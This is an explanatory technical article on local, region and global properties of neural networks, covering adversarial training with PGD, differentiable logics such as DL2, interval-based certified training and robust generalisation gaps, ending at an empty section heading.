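# Local Properties Around Training Points and Global Properties Over the Whole Input Domain in Neural Networks

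## What does it mean for a property to hold near the data, or everywhere?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, and training sets those constants so that the formula reproduces a collection of examples. The examples cover only a small fraction of the inputs the network could receive, but the people who build it often know something about how it should behave on the rest. For example, a slightly brightened photograph of a dog should still be classified as a dog, and adding floor space to a house should not lower its predicted price.

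There are two main ways to introduce such a rule into a network. Training can reward the network for satisfying the rule in small regions around the examples, or the designer can choose an architecture that satisfies it at every input, whatever parameter values training produces. Comparing these approaches requires some terms, including "global", which has several meanings in the literature.

### Networks, distances and two properties

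A neural network represents a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which takes n numbers and returns m (Albarghouthi, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). For the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, n is 784, because each image has 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A digit classifier returns ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score, written arg max f(x). The networks here mostly alternate two steps: an affine map, which multiplies the current vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, and a simple non-linear function applied to each coordinate, usually the ReLU, max(0, z). The *input domain* is the set of all inputs the network may receive, which for the digits is the cube [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴.

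"Near" needs a distance, and a norm supplies one. The Euclidean norm is ‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), and the maximum norm is ‖x‖∞ = max |xᵢ|. Two images lie within 0.1 of each other in the maximum norm if no single pixel differs by more than 0.1, however many pixels differ. The *epsilon-ball* around x collects everything within a chosen distance ε:

B(x; ε) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε }

In the maximum norm this "ball" is a cube. A *hyper-rectangle* gives each coordinate its own limits:

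H(l, u) = { x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i }

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, point out that a hyper-rectangle can describe a neighbourhood of a data point but can also be defined without using any data point. For example, a limit on an aircraft's speed can be stated without reference to a recorded flight.

Two properties will come up again and again. The *Lipschitz constant* of f, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) writes Lip(f), is the smallest L such that

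‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for all x and x′. For a smooth function of one variable it is simply the steepest slope. Restrict both points to one ball and the same formula gives a local Lipschitz constant, which can never exceed the global one. *Monotonicity* in coordinate i means that f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever xᵢ ≥ x′ᵢ and the other coordinates agree. Floor area and house price is one of Albarghouthi's examples; another is a patient's age and the estimated risk of complications in surgery.

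### What the quantifiers range over

A *local property* has this shape:

> for every training point x, and every x′ in B(x; ε): R(x, x′)

R compares the two inputs and their outputs. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) collects the versions in common use. Standard robustness requires ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ, which limits the change in output to a fixed amount. Lipschitz robustness requires ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖, which makes the limit proportional to the distance between the inputs. Classification robustness requires only that arg max f(x′) equal the correct class y of the training point.

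The outer quantifier ranges over a finite list of data points, and the inner one over the infinitely many points in a small region around each. Because x is a known data point, f(x) is a known number, and only f(x′) is unknown. People who check a finished network would like the list to cover every "relevant" ball, but, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, relevance has no formal characterisation here, so in practice they use the balls around a test set.

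A *region property* drops the data:

> for every x in the domain: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks score five possible advisories, and the lowest score wins. One of its rules, in the version Flinkow and colleagues give, applies whenever the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The angles between the aircraft can take any permitted value. In all these situations, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score, which would make it the worst option. The rule does not refer to any training examples, so it can be stated without the ACAS Xu training data, which are not public.

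A *global property*, in its most demanding form, has two free inputs:

> for every pair x, x′ in the domain: R(x, x′)

Monotonicity and a bound on the Lipschitz constant, when stated over the whole domain, both compare pairs of inputs from anywhere in it. So does global robustness, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to verify. It requires that a given output differ by at most δ between any two inputs in a box-shaped domain that lie within ε of each other in the maximum norm. This definition keeps the distance ε used in local robustness, but neither input has to be a data point.

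The lost anchor changes what a violation looks like. To refute the ACAS Xu rule it is enough to exhibit one bad input. To refute monotonicity takes two inputs, and each output may look perfectly reasonable alone. A prover has to follow two unknown computations at once and bound the difference between them. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, report that tools for local robustness cope with thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for the form of global robustness they study stopped at tens. (Their own method reaches layers of 500.)

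A rule that holds for all pairs of inputs also holds around any data points, as long as the domain contains the balls around them, but the converse is false. Where a region property falls in this order depends on how much of the domain satisfies P. If P is always true, the region is the whole domain. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that predicts a pendulum's next state from its current one. At every state, the predicted energy should not exceed the current energy. This property covers every input but does not compare pairs of inputs.

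Papers use the word "global" in different ways. Flinkow and colleagues apply it to the ACAS Xu rule because the rule does not refer to any data. Fukuda and colleagues, Athavale and colleagues, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) apply it to statements about pairs of inputs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson also add an "abstain" output, because no useful classifier can keep its label constant around every input. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), who present *DL2*, a system that turns logical rules into training penalties, use "global training" to mean searching for violations outside the training set. One of their examples is a Lipschitz condition between any point in the ball around one training example and any point in the ball around another. This condition covers points outside the training set, but only those inside balls around training examples.

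From here on, "local" describes any property stated for inputs within some distance of given data points, including the *DL2* condition. "Region" describes rules for inputs that meet a condition defined without reference to any data point, such as the ACAS Xu rule. "Global" describes properties that must hold for every input, or every pair of inputs, in the domain.

### Two functions that fit the same points

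Suppose the training data are the points (k, k) for every whole number k: input 0 goes with output 0, input 1 with output 1, and so on. Suppose the rule is monotonicity, and training produces

f(x) = x + 0.3 sin(2πx)

The sine term is zero at whole numbers, so f fits the data exactly. Its slope is 1 + 0.6π cos(2πx), which is about 2.88 at each data point and positive everywhere within 0.33 of one. f is therefore strictly increasing inside each of those balls, and a check for monotonicity confined to any one ball will pass. Between about 0.34 and 0.66 the slope is negative, and f falls from 0.59 to 0.41. The same dip occurs between every two neighbouring data points. For example, f(0.25) = 0.55 and f(0.75) = 0.45, so the larger input gets the smaller output.

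A bigger ball would not have caught the dip if every comparison has a data point at one end, as in the local pattern above. In that case f passes at every radius, because f(x′) is above f(k) for every x′ above k and below it for every x′ below. The dip shows up only when both inputs can move. If both range over a ball of radius 0.5 around each data point, the balls meet midway and cover the whole line, so an f that increased in each ball would increase everywhere.

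For a bound on the Lipschitz constant, take the rule that the output should never change faster than the input, L = 1, and the function

g(x) = x − 0.1 sin(2πx)

The function g also passes through every data point. Its slope is 1 − 0.2π cos(2πx), which is only 0.37 at the data points, at most 1 within 0.25 of them, and 1.63 midway between them. The local Lipschitz constant on each ball of radius 0.25 is therefore 1, and the global one is 1.63. Comparisons anchored at a data point understate the problem here too, because the change in g from that point is never more than about 1.14 times the distance. The ratio approaches 1.63 only for two inputs close together near a midpoint. Since g increases everywhere, it satisfies monotonicity globally even though it breaks the Lipschitz rule.

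The identity function, h(x) = x, fits the same data with no error and obeys both rules at every input. The data are therefore compatible with both rules holding everywhere, but f, g and h all fit the data and pass the local checks, so these tests are not enough to single out h.

On a line, modest balls around the data points can cover the whole domain, but with images they cover almost none of it. Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Casadio and colleagues trained on it with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a cube of that radius takes up at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the domain, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, and all 60,000 together take up less than 10⁻⁵⁴³. Volume is a crude measure, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, as Albarghouthi remarks. What a network does with them may not matter, but that is a judgement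 about which inputs are important, and it needs a separate argument.

### Stated where, shown how, and right for what?

The quantifiers specify which inputs a rule covers, but not whether anyone has shown that the network obeys it. A training penalty *encourages* a property. Random samples *test* it, as does a search such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows gradients towards a violation. Only a mathematical argument *proves* it, either by verifying the finished network or by relying on a form of network that cannot break the rule. People do prove local properties, and the only evidence for a global property may be a search that found no violation.

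Testing a network only on random points can make it seem more robust than it is. Flinkow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no penalty for breaking any rule, then checked standard robustness around test images with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The network satisfied the property on 85.64% of random points within ε of the test images, but on only 0.49% of points found by a PGD search.

Casadio and colleagues keep three measures apart for this reason: the share of random samples that comply, the share of data points where an attack fails, and the share where the rule provably holds throughout the ball. For the last, they used the Marabou verifier on small networks and 200 test images. A Fashion-MNIST network trained for Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 provably met their standard-robustness rule around all 200 images, but the Lipschitz rule it was trained for could not be proved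 around any of them. The Lipschitz rule is stricter, which helps explain the gap. Over a distance of 0.1, it lets the output move by at most 1, while their standard rule allowed 10. They also describe Lipschitz robustness as not yet feasible for solvers of that kind, so the lack of proofs is weak evidence about how the network behaves near any particular image.

Proving that a network satisfies a property does not show that the property is desirable. Casadio and colleagues call a property "globally desirable" if one would want it to hold wherever an input lies, which is another sense of "global", and they say classification robustness does not qualify. Suppose a network scores a blurred digit as 51% likely to be a 7. A small smudge that lowers this to 49% and changes the answer to 9 violates classification robustness, even though the output has barely changed and the network's uncertainty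 was justified. A smudge that raises the score to 91% satisfies it, even though something has plainly gone wrong. Standard robustness correctly allows the first change and rules out the second.

A specification can use the wrong region as well as the wrong comparison. Flinkow and colleagues note that when a network takes sentences as vectors of numbers, the ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence. A proof over that ball then covers no other input that a person would type. Albarghouthi is among those who think choosing the specification is harder than verifying that a network meets it.

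The sine example has the same difficulty. So far we have treated f as the faulty function and the identity as the good one because we assumed that the true function was monotonic. But if x is time in years and someone took every measurement on 1 January, a quantity with a steady upward trend and a strong seasonal swing would produce exactly these data. Then f could be the true curve, and a network built to be monotonic everywhere would necessarily miss the decline between May and August.

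## How does training enforce a property around training points?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make the average prediction loss over the training examples small. The loss L(x, y; f_θ) is a number that grows as the output of the network f_θ for input x moves away from the correct answer y. The average depends only on the outputs at the examples, so it does not directly limit what the network does a short distance away.

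*Adversarial training* replaces the loss at each example with the largest loss anywhere in the ball around it. Flinkow and colleagues write the new objective as

minimise over θ: E [ max over x′ in B(x; ε) of L(x′, y; f_θ) ]

where E is the average over the examples (x, y). Computing the inner maximum exactly is far too slow to do at every training step, so in practice a search approximates it.

### The search and the update

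The oldest version of the search takes a single step. Casadio and colleagues give it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the loss. In the maximum norm every pixel has its own allowance of ε, so if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the worst point in the ball would use the whole allowance at every pixel, in whichever direction raises the loss. Real networks are not linear, and PGD therefore takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

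x′ ← clip( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′)) )

The clip operation moves each out-of-range pixel to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. This is the "projection" in the name. Since the search can get stuck, people usually run it from several random starting points in the ball and keep the result with the highest loss.

The second half of the loop treats x′ as an ordinary training example. It holds x′ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss there with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After this update, x′ may no longer be the worst point, so the search has to start again the next time the original example comes up.

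Random noise is a poor substitute for this search, as a linear score shows. Suppose each of 784 pixels has weight +0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 0.3. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the worst perturbation changes the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 2.35. If every pixel instead changes by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the change is only about 0.05. The worst-case change is about 48 times this standard deviation, and the ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Casadio and colleagues found a matching effect in training, where their networks trained on randomly perturbed copies of the images were even less robust to attack than networks trained with no robustness method.

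### Turning a rule into a loss

The prediction loss only measures wrong answers. To train for some other rule φ, one needs a number that measures how badly the network breaks φ, and a differentiable logic supplies it. Flinkow and colleagues combine the two in one objective:

minimise over θ: E [ λ L(x, y; f_θ) + (1 − λ) max over x′ in B(x; ε) of ⟦φ⟧(x, x′, y; f_θ) ]

Here ⟦φ⟧ is the logical loss and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its balance with the prediction loss. The objective needs the prediction loss because a network that returns the same output for every input satisfies any limit on how much the output may change. Choosing λ by hand is awkward when the two losses have different scales, so Flinkow and colleagues use the GradNorm algorithm to adjust the balance during training. The objective keeps the same form if a hyper-rectangle replaces the ball, and they trained a drone controller with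 hyper-rectangles.

In *DL2*, the logic of Fischer and colleagues, a loss of 0 means that the rule holds, and any positive number measures a violation. Three translations do most of the work:

- t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0)
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the losses of A and B
- "A or B" becomes their product

*DL2* adds the losses of A and B to get the loss of "A and B", and multiplies them to get the loss of "A or B". Losses are never negative, so the sum is zero only if both are zero, and the product is zero if either is. The loss of a compound rule is therefore zero exactly when the rule holds, which is the first theorem in the *DL2* paper. An overview table in the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues swaps the sum and the product. That must be a mistake, because "A and B" would then count as satisfied whenever A held and B failed. The original version also appears in *Comparing Differentiable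 Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) and in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), which formalises several of these logics in a proof assistant. The mistake is easy to make because multiplication does stand for "and" in product logic, a fuzzy logic that scores truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

Take the rule that the output may change by at most δ. Its *DL2* loss is

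max( 0, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ − δ )

Suppose δ = 0.05, and a classifier with three classes gives the scores (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) at x and (0.78, 0.15, 0.07) at x′. The scores change by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. The maximum norm of the change is 0.12, so the loss is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. The rule can also be written as three rules joined by "and", one for each score. The excesses over δ are then 0.07, 0.03 and 0, and the loss is their sum, 0.10. Both losses are zero for the same networks, but the first passes a gradient only through the score that changed most, while the second passes one through every score that changed by more than δ. Fischer and colleagues use the second form when they search for inputs that meet a condition of this kind, because it makes the search much faster.

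With the sum, writing the same condition twice doubles the penalty. Taking the larger violation instead would avoid this, but it would ignore the smaller one. According to Affeldt and colleagues, Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that some such compromise is unavoidable, because no way of scoring "and" can be unaffected by repetition, give the same result whatever order its parts are grouped in, and also reflect an improvement in any part.

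The choice of loss also affects the search for violations. In the objective above, the search maximises ⟦φ⟧. At a point where the output has changed by 0.03, less than the permitted 0.05, the *DL2* loss and its gradient are both 0, so the search has no direction to follow. Fischer and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the *negated* rule. At the same point, this loss is 0.02 and falls as the output change grows, so its gradient leads towards a violation. Once the change passes 0.05, where ⟦φ⟧ does have a gradient, the negated rule's loss and gradient are both 0. The search then stops at whatever violation it has reached, which need not be the worst.

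They also use clipping to enforce the condition "x′ lies in the ball" exactly, instead of adding it to the loss as a term. Such a term could differ greatly in size from the rest of the loss, and gradient descent would tend to reduce one but not the other.

### Training-set constraints and "global" constraints

Fischer and colleagues sort their rules by where the inputs come from. In a *training-set constraint*, every input is an actual training example, so there is nothing to search for. One such constraint requires the distance between the outputs for two random training images to be less than L times the distance between the images. In a *global constraint*, at least one input ranges over a set of possible values. Their global robustness rule requires the log-probability of the correct class to stay above a threshold for every valid image within ε of a training image. The Lipschitz condition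 between two balls, described earlier, is also a global constraint.

Both are local properties in the sense used here, but letting the images move inside the balls makes a large difference. An MNIST network trained without any rule met the Lipschitz condition for 9.65% of the pairs of actual images, but for none of the pairs when the test let both images move. After training with *DL2*, the figures were 99.90% and 100.00%. Fischer and colleagues call this measure "constraint accuracy", but as Casadio and colleagues point out, it comes from an attack, so it counts failed searches, not proofs. Training-set constraints roughly doubled the time per pass through the data, and global ones multiplied it by about ten.

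One of their global constraints applies outside the balls. For any point on the straight line between two training images, it requires the output probabilities to be close to the corresponding point between the two images' outputs. The point halfway between a 3 and a 7 is a faint superposition of both digits, which may be far from every training image. Training helped much less with this constraint. Compliance on MNIST rose from 17.58% to 42.19%, whereas compliance with robustness in the ball rose from 0% to 99.96%. The constraint still covers only points on lines between pairs of training images.

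### A digit classifier trained to change slowly

Flinkow and colleagues compared networks trained with the mixed objective to the digit classifier they had trained with no penalty. All the networks were small convolutional networks, which slide the same set of weights across the image, and the rule was again standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. They trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, ran PGD for 20 steps with 30 random restarts, and measured the results on the test images.

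| Share of test images (%) | No logical loss | *DL2* | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 99.30 | 96.96 | 86.27 |
| Rule holds at a random point | 85.64 | 98.08 | 99.15 |
| Rule holds at the PGD point | 0.49 | 92.38 | 92.18 |

The last row changes most, with the search failing for more than 90% of images after training with either logic. Both logics had about the same figure under attack, but the fuzzy network misclassified nearly 14% of the test images, compared with 3% for the *DL2* network. Each column shows the best of the last ten epochs, ranked by the product of its three figures on those same test images, so the results probably slightly overstate performance.

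A violation found by PGD is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on the two inputs and compare the outputs. PGD found no violation around 92.38% of the test images, so the rule fails around at least 7.62% of them. For the rest, we know only that one search, with one loss and a limited number of steps, found no violation. The true share of images with no violation anywhere in the ball could be as high as 92.38% or as low as zero.

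Zero is not a far-fetched possibility. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained small MNIST networks so that the correct digit would keep the highest score throughout a ball of radius 0.2. They ran PGD on the test images and then gave the Marabou verifier 30 seconds for each ball in a random subset of them. These are averages over five training runs:

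| Logic used in training | PGD finds no violation (%) | Marabou proves the rule (%) | Undecided after 30 seconds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DL2* | 70.4 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Product fuzzy logic | 94.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 67.7 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The fuzzy network is the best of the three by the first column and the worst by the second. Timeouts don't explain the low second result, because the verifier refuted the rule in all but 0.5% of cases, which it left undecided. The PGD search maximized the same fuzzy loss that the network trained on, and that loss is flat wherever the rule holds, so the search had no gradient to follow there. For the fuzzy networks, the rule held at 94.3% of the points PGD found, barely below the 95.3% at random points. Flinkow and colleagues then attacked the same networks with the loss from Quantitative Linear Logic, which is negative where a rule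 holds and still has a slope there, and the 94.3% fell to 0.3%. For *DL2*, the figure fell from 70.4% to 23.1%.

So the fuzzy networks had learned very little about the rule from training, and the search used to evaluate them had the same defect as the search used to train them. PGD is not always this misleading. In another of their tests, with a radius of 0.1 and the simpler rule that the correct digit's score stay above a fixed value, networks trained with Quantitative Linear Logic passed PGD for every image, and Marabou proved the rule for 93.4% of the balls it tried and timed out on the remaining 6.6%. The 2025 experiment used a different rule and a larger radius, and its results include no verified figures, so these numbers don't show how far its 92.38% is from the true value. An attack with a second, differently shaped loss would be a first check that takes little compute.

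### Replacing the search with a bound

PGD underestimates the worst loss in the ball, because the best point it finds may not be the maximum. *Certified training* works from the other side. It replaces the inner maximum with a quantity U that provably cannot be smaller:

loss at the PGD point ≤ true worst loss in the ball ≤ U

Training that reduces U lowers an upper bound on the loss at every point in the ball, including points that no search would have found.

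The simplest way to get such a ceiling is to pass intervals through the network instead of numbers. Suppose an image has just two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4), and ε = 0.1. The first pixel then ranges over [0.4, 0.6] and the second over [0.3, 0.5]. Let the network have two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

and let m = h₂ − h₁ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the only other class. The network is right whenever m is positive, and at x itself m = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

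The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h₁ lies in [0, 0.3]. Similarly, h₂ lies in [0.7, 1.1]. The margin m is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and at most 1.1 − 0 = 1.1. Since 0.4 is positive, this calculation proves that the network gives the correct answer at every point in the square.

The same method works for a layer of any size. If the input intervals have midpoints c and half-widths r, the affine map Wx + b produces intervals with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. Computing the intervals for the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

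Training with the bound means computing the prediction loss at the lower bound on the margin m, which gives an upper bound on the loss around x. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the loss at x is 0.37 and the upper bound, at m = 0.4, is 0.51. The upper bound depends on the weights through sums, products and maxima, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss. The method also works for a limit δ on output change. Here m can fall by at most 0.4 from its value at x and rise by at most 0.3, so the intervals prove that the change stays within δ for any δ of 0.4 or more.

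The upper bound is usually too high. The true minimum of m in the square is 0.6, but the interval calculation gives 0.4 because it combines the smallest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the largest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.6, and no single input gives both. If ε grows to 0.25, the calculation gives a lower limit of −0.2 and proves nothing, although the true minimum is still 0.3. In deep networks this gap can grow from layer to layer, and training against the bound has to find weights that both keep the intervals narrow and give correct answers.

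A low average upper bound on the loss does not guarantee the property for any single example, and the weights change with every update. Proving the property requires recomputing the bounds for each ball with the final weights. The proof covers only the balls where the lower bound on the margin is positive, and it guarantees nothing outside them. In the example, subtracting 1000 · max(0, x₁ − 0.6) from the margin does not change the interval proof or its lower bound of 0.4, because x₁ is at most 0.6 in the original square and the new term is zero there. At (0.61, 0.4), just outside the square, the margin drops from 0.8 to −9.2 and the network gives the wrong answer. There is no particular reason for training to produce such a sharp drop, but the proof does not rule it out.

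### How much of the domain do the balls cover?

Like the cubes of radius 0.1 around the Fashion-MNIST images, the larger cubes in the MNIST experiment cover almost none of the input domain. With ε = 0.3, each fills at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷⁴ of the domain, and all 60,000 together fill less than 10⁻¹⁶⁹. The actual fraction is even smaller because a black pixel can only get brighter, which halves its interval. For an image with 600 black pixels, this shrinks the cube by a further factor of 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰.

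For classification, enlarging the balls around the training images cannot produce a global guarantee. The balls are cubes, and for the volumes of 60,000 of them to add up to that of the whole domain, ε would have to be at least 0.493. At 0.5, every cube contains the uniform mid-grey image, so a classifier that kept the correct label throughout each cube would have to give that image every label at once, which is impossible.

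Realistic images also fill a vanishingly small part of the pixel cube, so the volume outside the balls may contain nothing that anyone cares about. For example, if a digit's brightest pixel is 1, the versions of it from full brightness down to black form a line segment, which has no volume in 784 dimensions. Two balls of radius 0.3, centred on the versions at 30% and 70% brightness, cover the whole segment, because the first reaches from 0 to 60% and the second from 40% to 100%. Two examples are therefore enough for this family of images, and it doesn't matter that the balls fill almost none of the domain.

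But a realistic image can still lie outside every ball. If a digit with sharp edges is shifted one pixel to the right, people still read it as the same digit, but some pixels along its edges change from black to white. The shifted image is then at distance 1 from the original in the maximum norm, more than three times the radius used in the experiment. A proof for every ball in the training set does not cover the shifted image unless it lies close to another training image. Volume cannot distinguish the dimmed digit from the shifted one. That requires knowing how far new images lie from the nearest training image and how the network behaves between them.

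## Does a property learned around training points hold at new data from the same source?

A new image from the same source as the training images usually falls outside all the balls around them. Much of the research on such images uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. At that rate, it would take about 10³¹ training images to bring the typical Euclidean distance down to 1, which is still seven times the radius of the balls they tested, 36/255. So if a property holds around new images, the network must have learned something that carries over to them, because overlap with the training balls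 can't explain it.

### The robust gap and the ordinary gap

For a trained network and a local rule with radius ε, let A_train be the share of training points for which the rule holds throughout the ball of radius ε around the point. Let A_new be the probability that the rule holds throughout the ball around a new point from the same source. The *robust generalisation gap* is A_train − A_new. When ε is 0, each ball contains only its centre, and for classification the gap is the ordinary difference between training and test accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* explains that computing A_new exactly would require the whole distribution of images, so people estimate it from a finite test set.

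The gap between training and test accuracy can be much larger under attack than on unaltered images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network against the PGD attack until it withstood the attack on nearly all training images. It did so on only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so its gap on unaltered images was at most 13 points.

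A small set of errors can fall inside the balls around many inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier is wrong only on ten separate intervals, each 0.001 wide. With ε = 0.02, the rule fails at every point within 0.02 of an interval. It therefore fails in a zone 0.041 wide around each interval, and the ten zones cover 41% of the inputs. If no training point falls in these zones, the rule holds around every training point but around only 59% of new ones. Ordinary accuracy drops much less, from 100% on the training points to 99% on new ones.

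### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this problem can persist whatever the training method. Their data model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d coordinates and is given by x = yθ + σg, where θ is a fixed vector that the learner isn't given and g is random noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. For example, if every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, d = 10,000 and σ = 5, then each coordinate of x is mostly noise.

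A single training example is still enough for an accurate classifier. The classifier sets w = yx from that example and labels a new input by the sign of the score w·x. Over 10,000 coordinates the signal adds up while the noise mostly cancels, so the score in favour of the correct class averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The classifier therefore mislabels about one input in 20,000.

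If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε = 0.25, the worst attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, as with the linear score in the earlier comparison with random noise. The weights average about 4.07 in absolute value, nearly all of it noise copied from the training example. Without an attack, the noise in w mostly cancels, but under the worst attack all of it lowers the score. The score falls by about 10,170, which is more than its average, and the attack succeeds on more than half of new inputs.

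Averaging yx over several examples reduces the noise in w. Here, four examples reduce the error under attack to about 0.03%, but the number of examples needed grows with the dimension. With d = 10⁸ and σ = 50, one example gives about the same ordinary accuracy as before, but even averaging 100 examples leaves the error under attack above 50%. In general, if σ grows like the fourth root of d, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, while robustness requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

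A better algorithm could improve on this by at most a logarithmic factor. Schmidt and colleagues drew θ at random and showed that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half. With so few examples, every coordinate of the best estimate of θ is small enough that the attacker can subtract the estimate from each new input in class +1 and add it to each in class −1. Given the training data, inputs from the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. A robust classifier does exist in the concrete case, since using the true θ as w would lose only 2,500 of the 10,000 points of score, but the training data don't contain enough information to find it.

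The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which each coordinate is either +1 or −1. An attack with ε below 1 cannot change a coordinate's sign, so rounding each coordinate removes the perturbation, and one example is again enough. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and building thresholds into a network's first layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the thresholds made no significant difference.

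Prach and Lampert constructed a case in which the extra training data needed for robustness grows exponentially with the dimension. All coordinates but the last are random signs, and the label is a fixed function of those signs with no pattern. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign gives the label. A classifier can be accurate using only that coordinate, but an attacker can set it to 0. A robust classifier must therefore get the label from the other signs, and it can learn the label only for the combinations in its training set. With a million training examples, 27 coordinates are enough to keep any learner below 51% robust accuracy, on average over all such functions.

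The theorem applies to patternless data, so it gives no figure for the photographs in CIFAR-10, but Prach and Lampert found something similar there. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Components 513 to 3,072 hold about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them alone reached 85% test accuracy. A robust classifier cannot use such faint signals. The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance, and a robust network could fit the training images well from these, but even a standard network reached only 43% on test images. When Prach and Lampert combined the two sets and left out the components in between, a standard network scored 86% and a robust one 35%.

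### A guarantee from nearby training points

A local property can in principle guarantee good behaviour on new data, if there are enough training points. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of labelled examples into K cells, which they fix before seeing the training data. They then suppose that whenever a training example and any other possible example share a cell, the network's losses on the two differ by at most a. If losses lie between 0 and M, and the n training examples are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − η

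|expected loss − training loss| ≤ a + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/η)) / n )

The term a accounts for the error from judging a new example by a training example in the same cell. The square root accounts for the difference between the share of training examples in a cell and the cell's true probability. These differences add up over K cells, so n has to be large compared with K.

Suppose a classifier gives the same answer everywhere within r of each training point. If each cell is less than r wide in every coordinate and contains only one label, then a is 0 for the ordinary error rate. If the cells are less than r/2 wide, some robustness also carries over to new points. The ball of radius r/2 around a new point then lies inside the ball of radius r around any training point in the same cell, so if the classifier is correct throughout the larger ball, it is also correct throughout the smaller one.

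The trouble is the number of cells. Take r = 0.1, two labels, 60,000 examples and 95% confidence:

| Inputs, each between 0 and 1 | Cells | Bound on the ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 2,000 | 22 points |
| 5 | 200,000 | more than 100 points |

With five inputs, the bound already exceeds 100%, the highest possible error rate, so it is useless. For MNIST with r = 0.3, each of the 784 pixels needs four intervals. Together with the ten labels, this gives about 10⁴⁷³ cells and a bound of about 10²³⁴.

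Xu and Mannor recognised this dependence as a disadvantage, according to *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022). That paper derives a tighter bound from the training examples and reports an exponential improvement on common datasets. Real images occupy far fewer cells than the whole pixel cube. Prach and Lampert estimate from nearest-neighbour distances that CIFAR-10 behaves as though it had about 28 dimensions, not 3,072. But even in 28 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest training image requires about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images. This limits any guarantee that relies on a very close training image.

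But a useless bound is not evidence that a network generalises badly. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that trained it is not robust in Xu and Mannor's sense. Finding out how well a trained network performs around new images requires measurement.

### How much does more data help?

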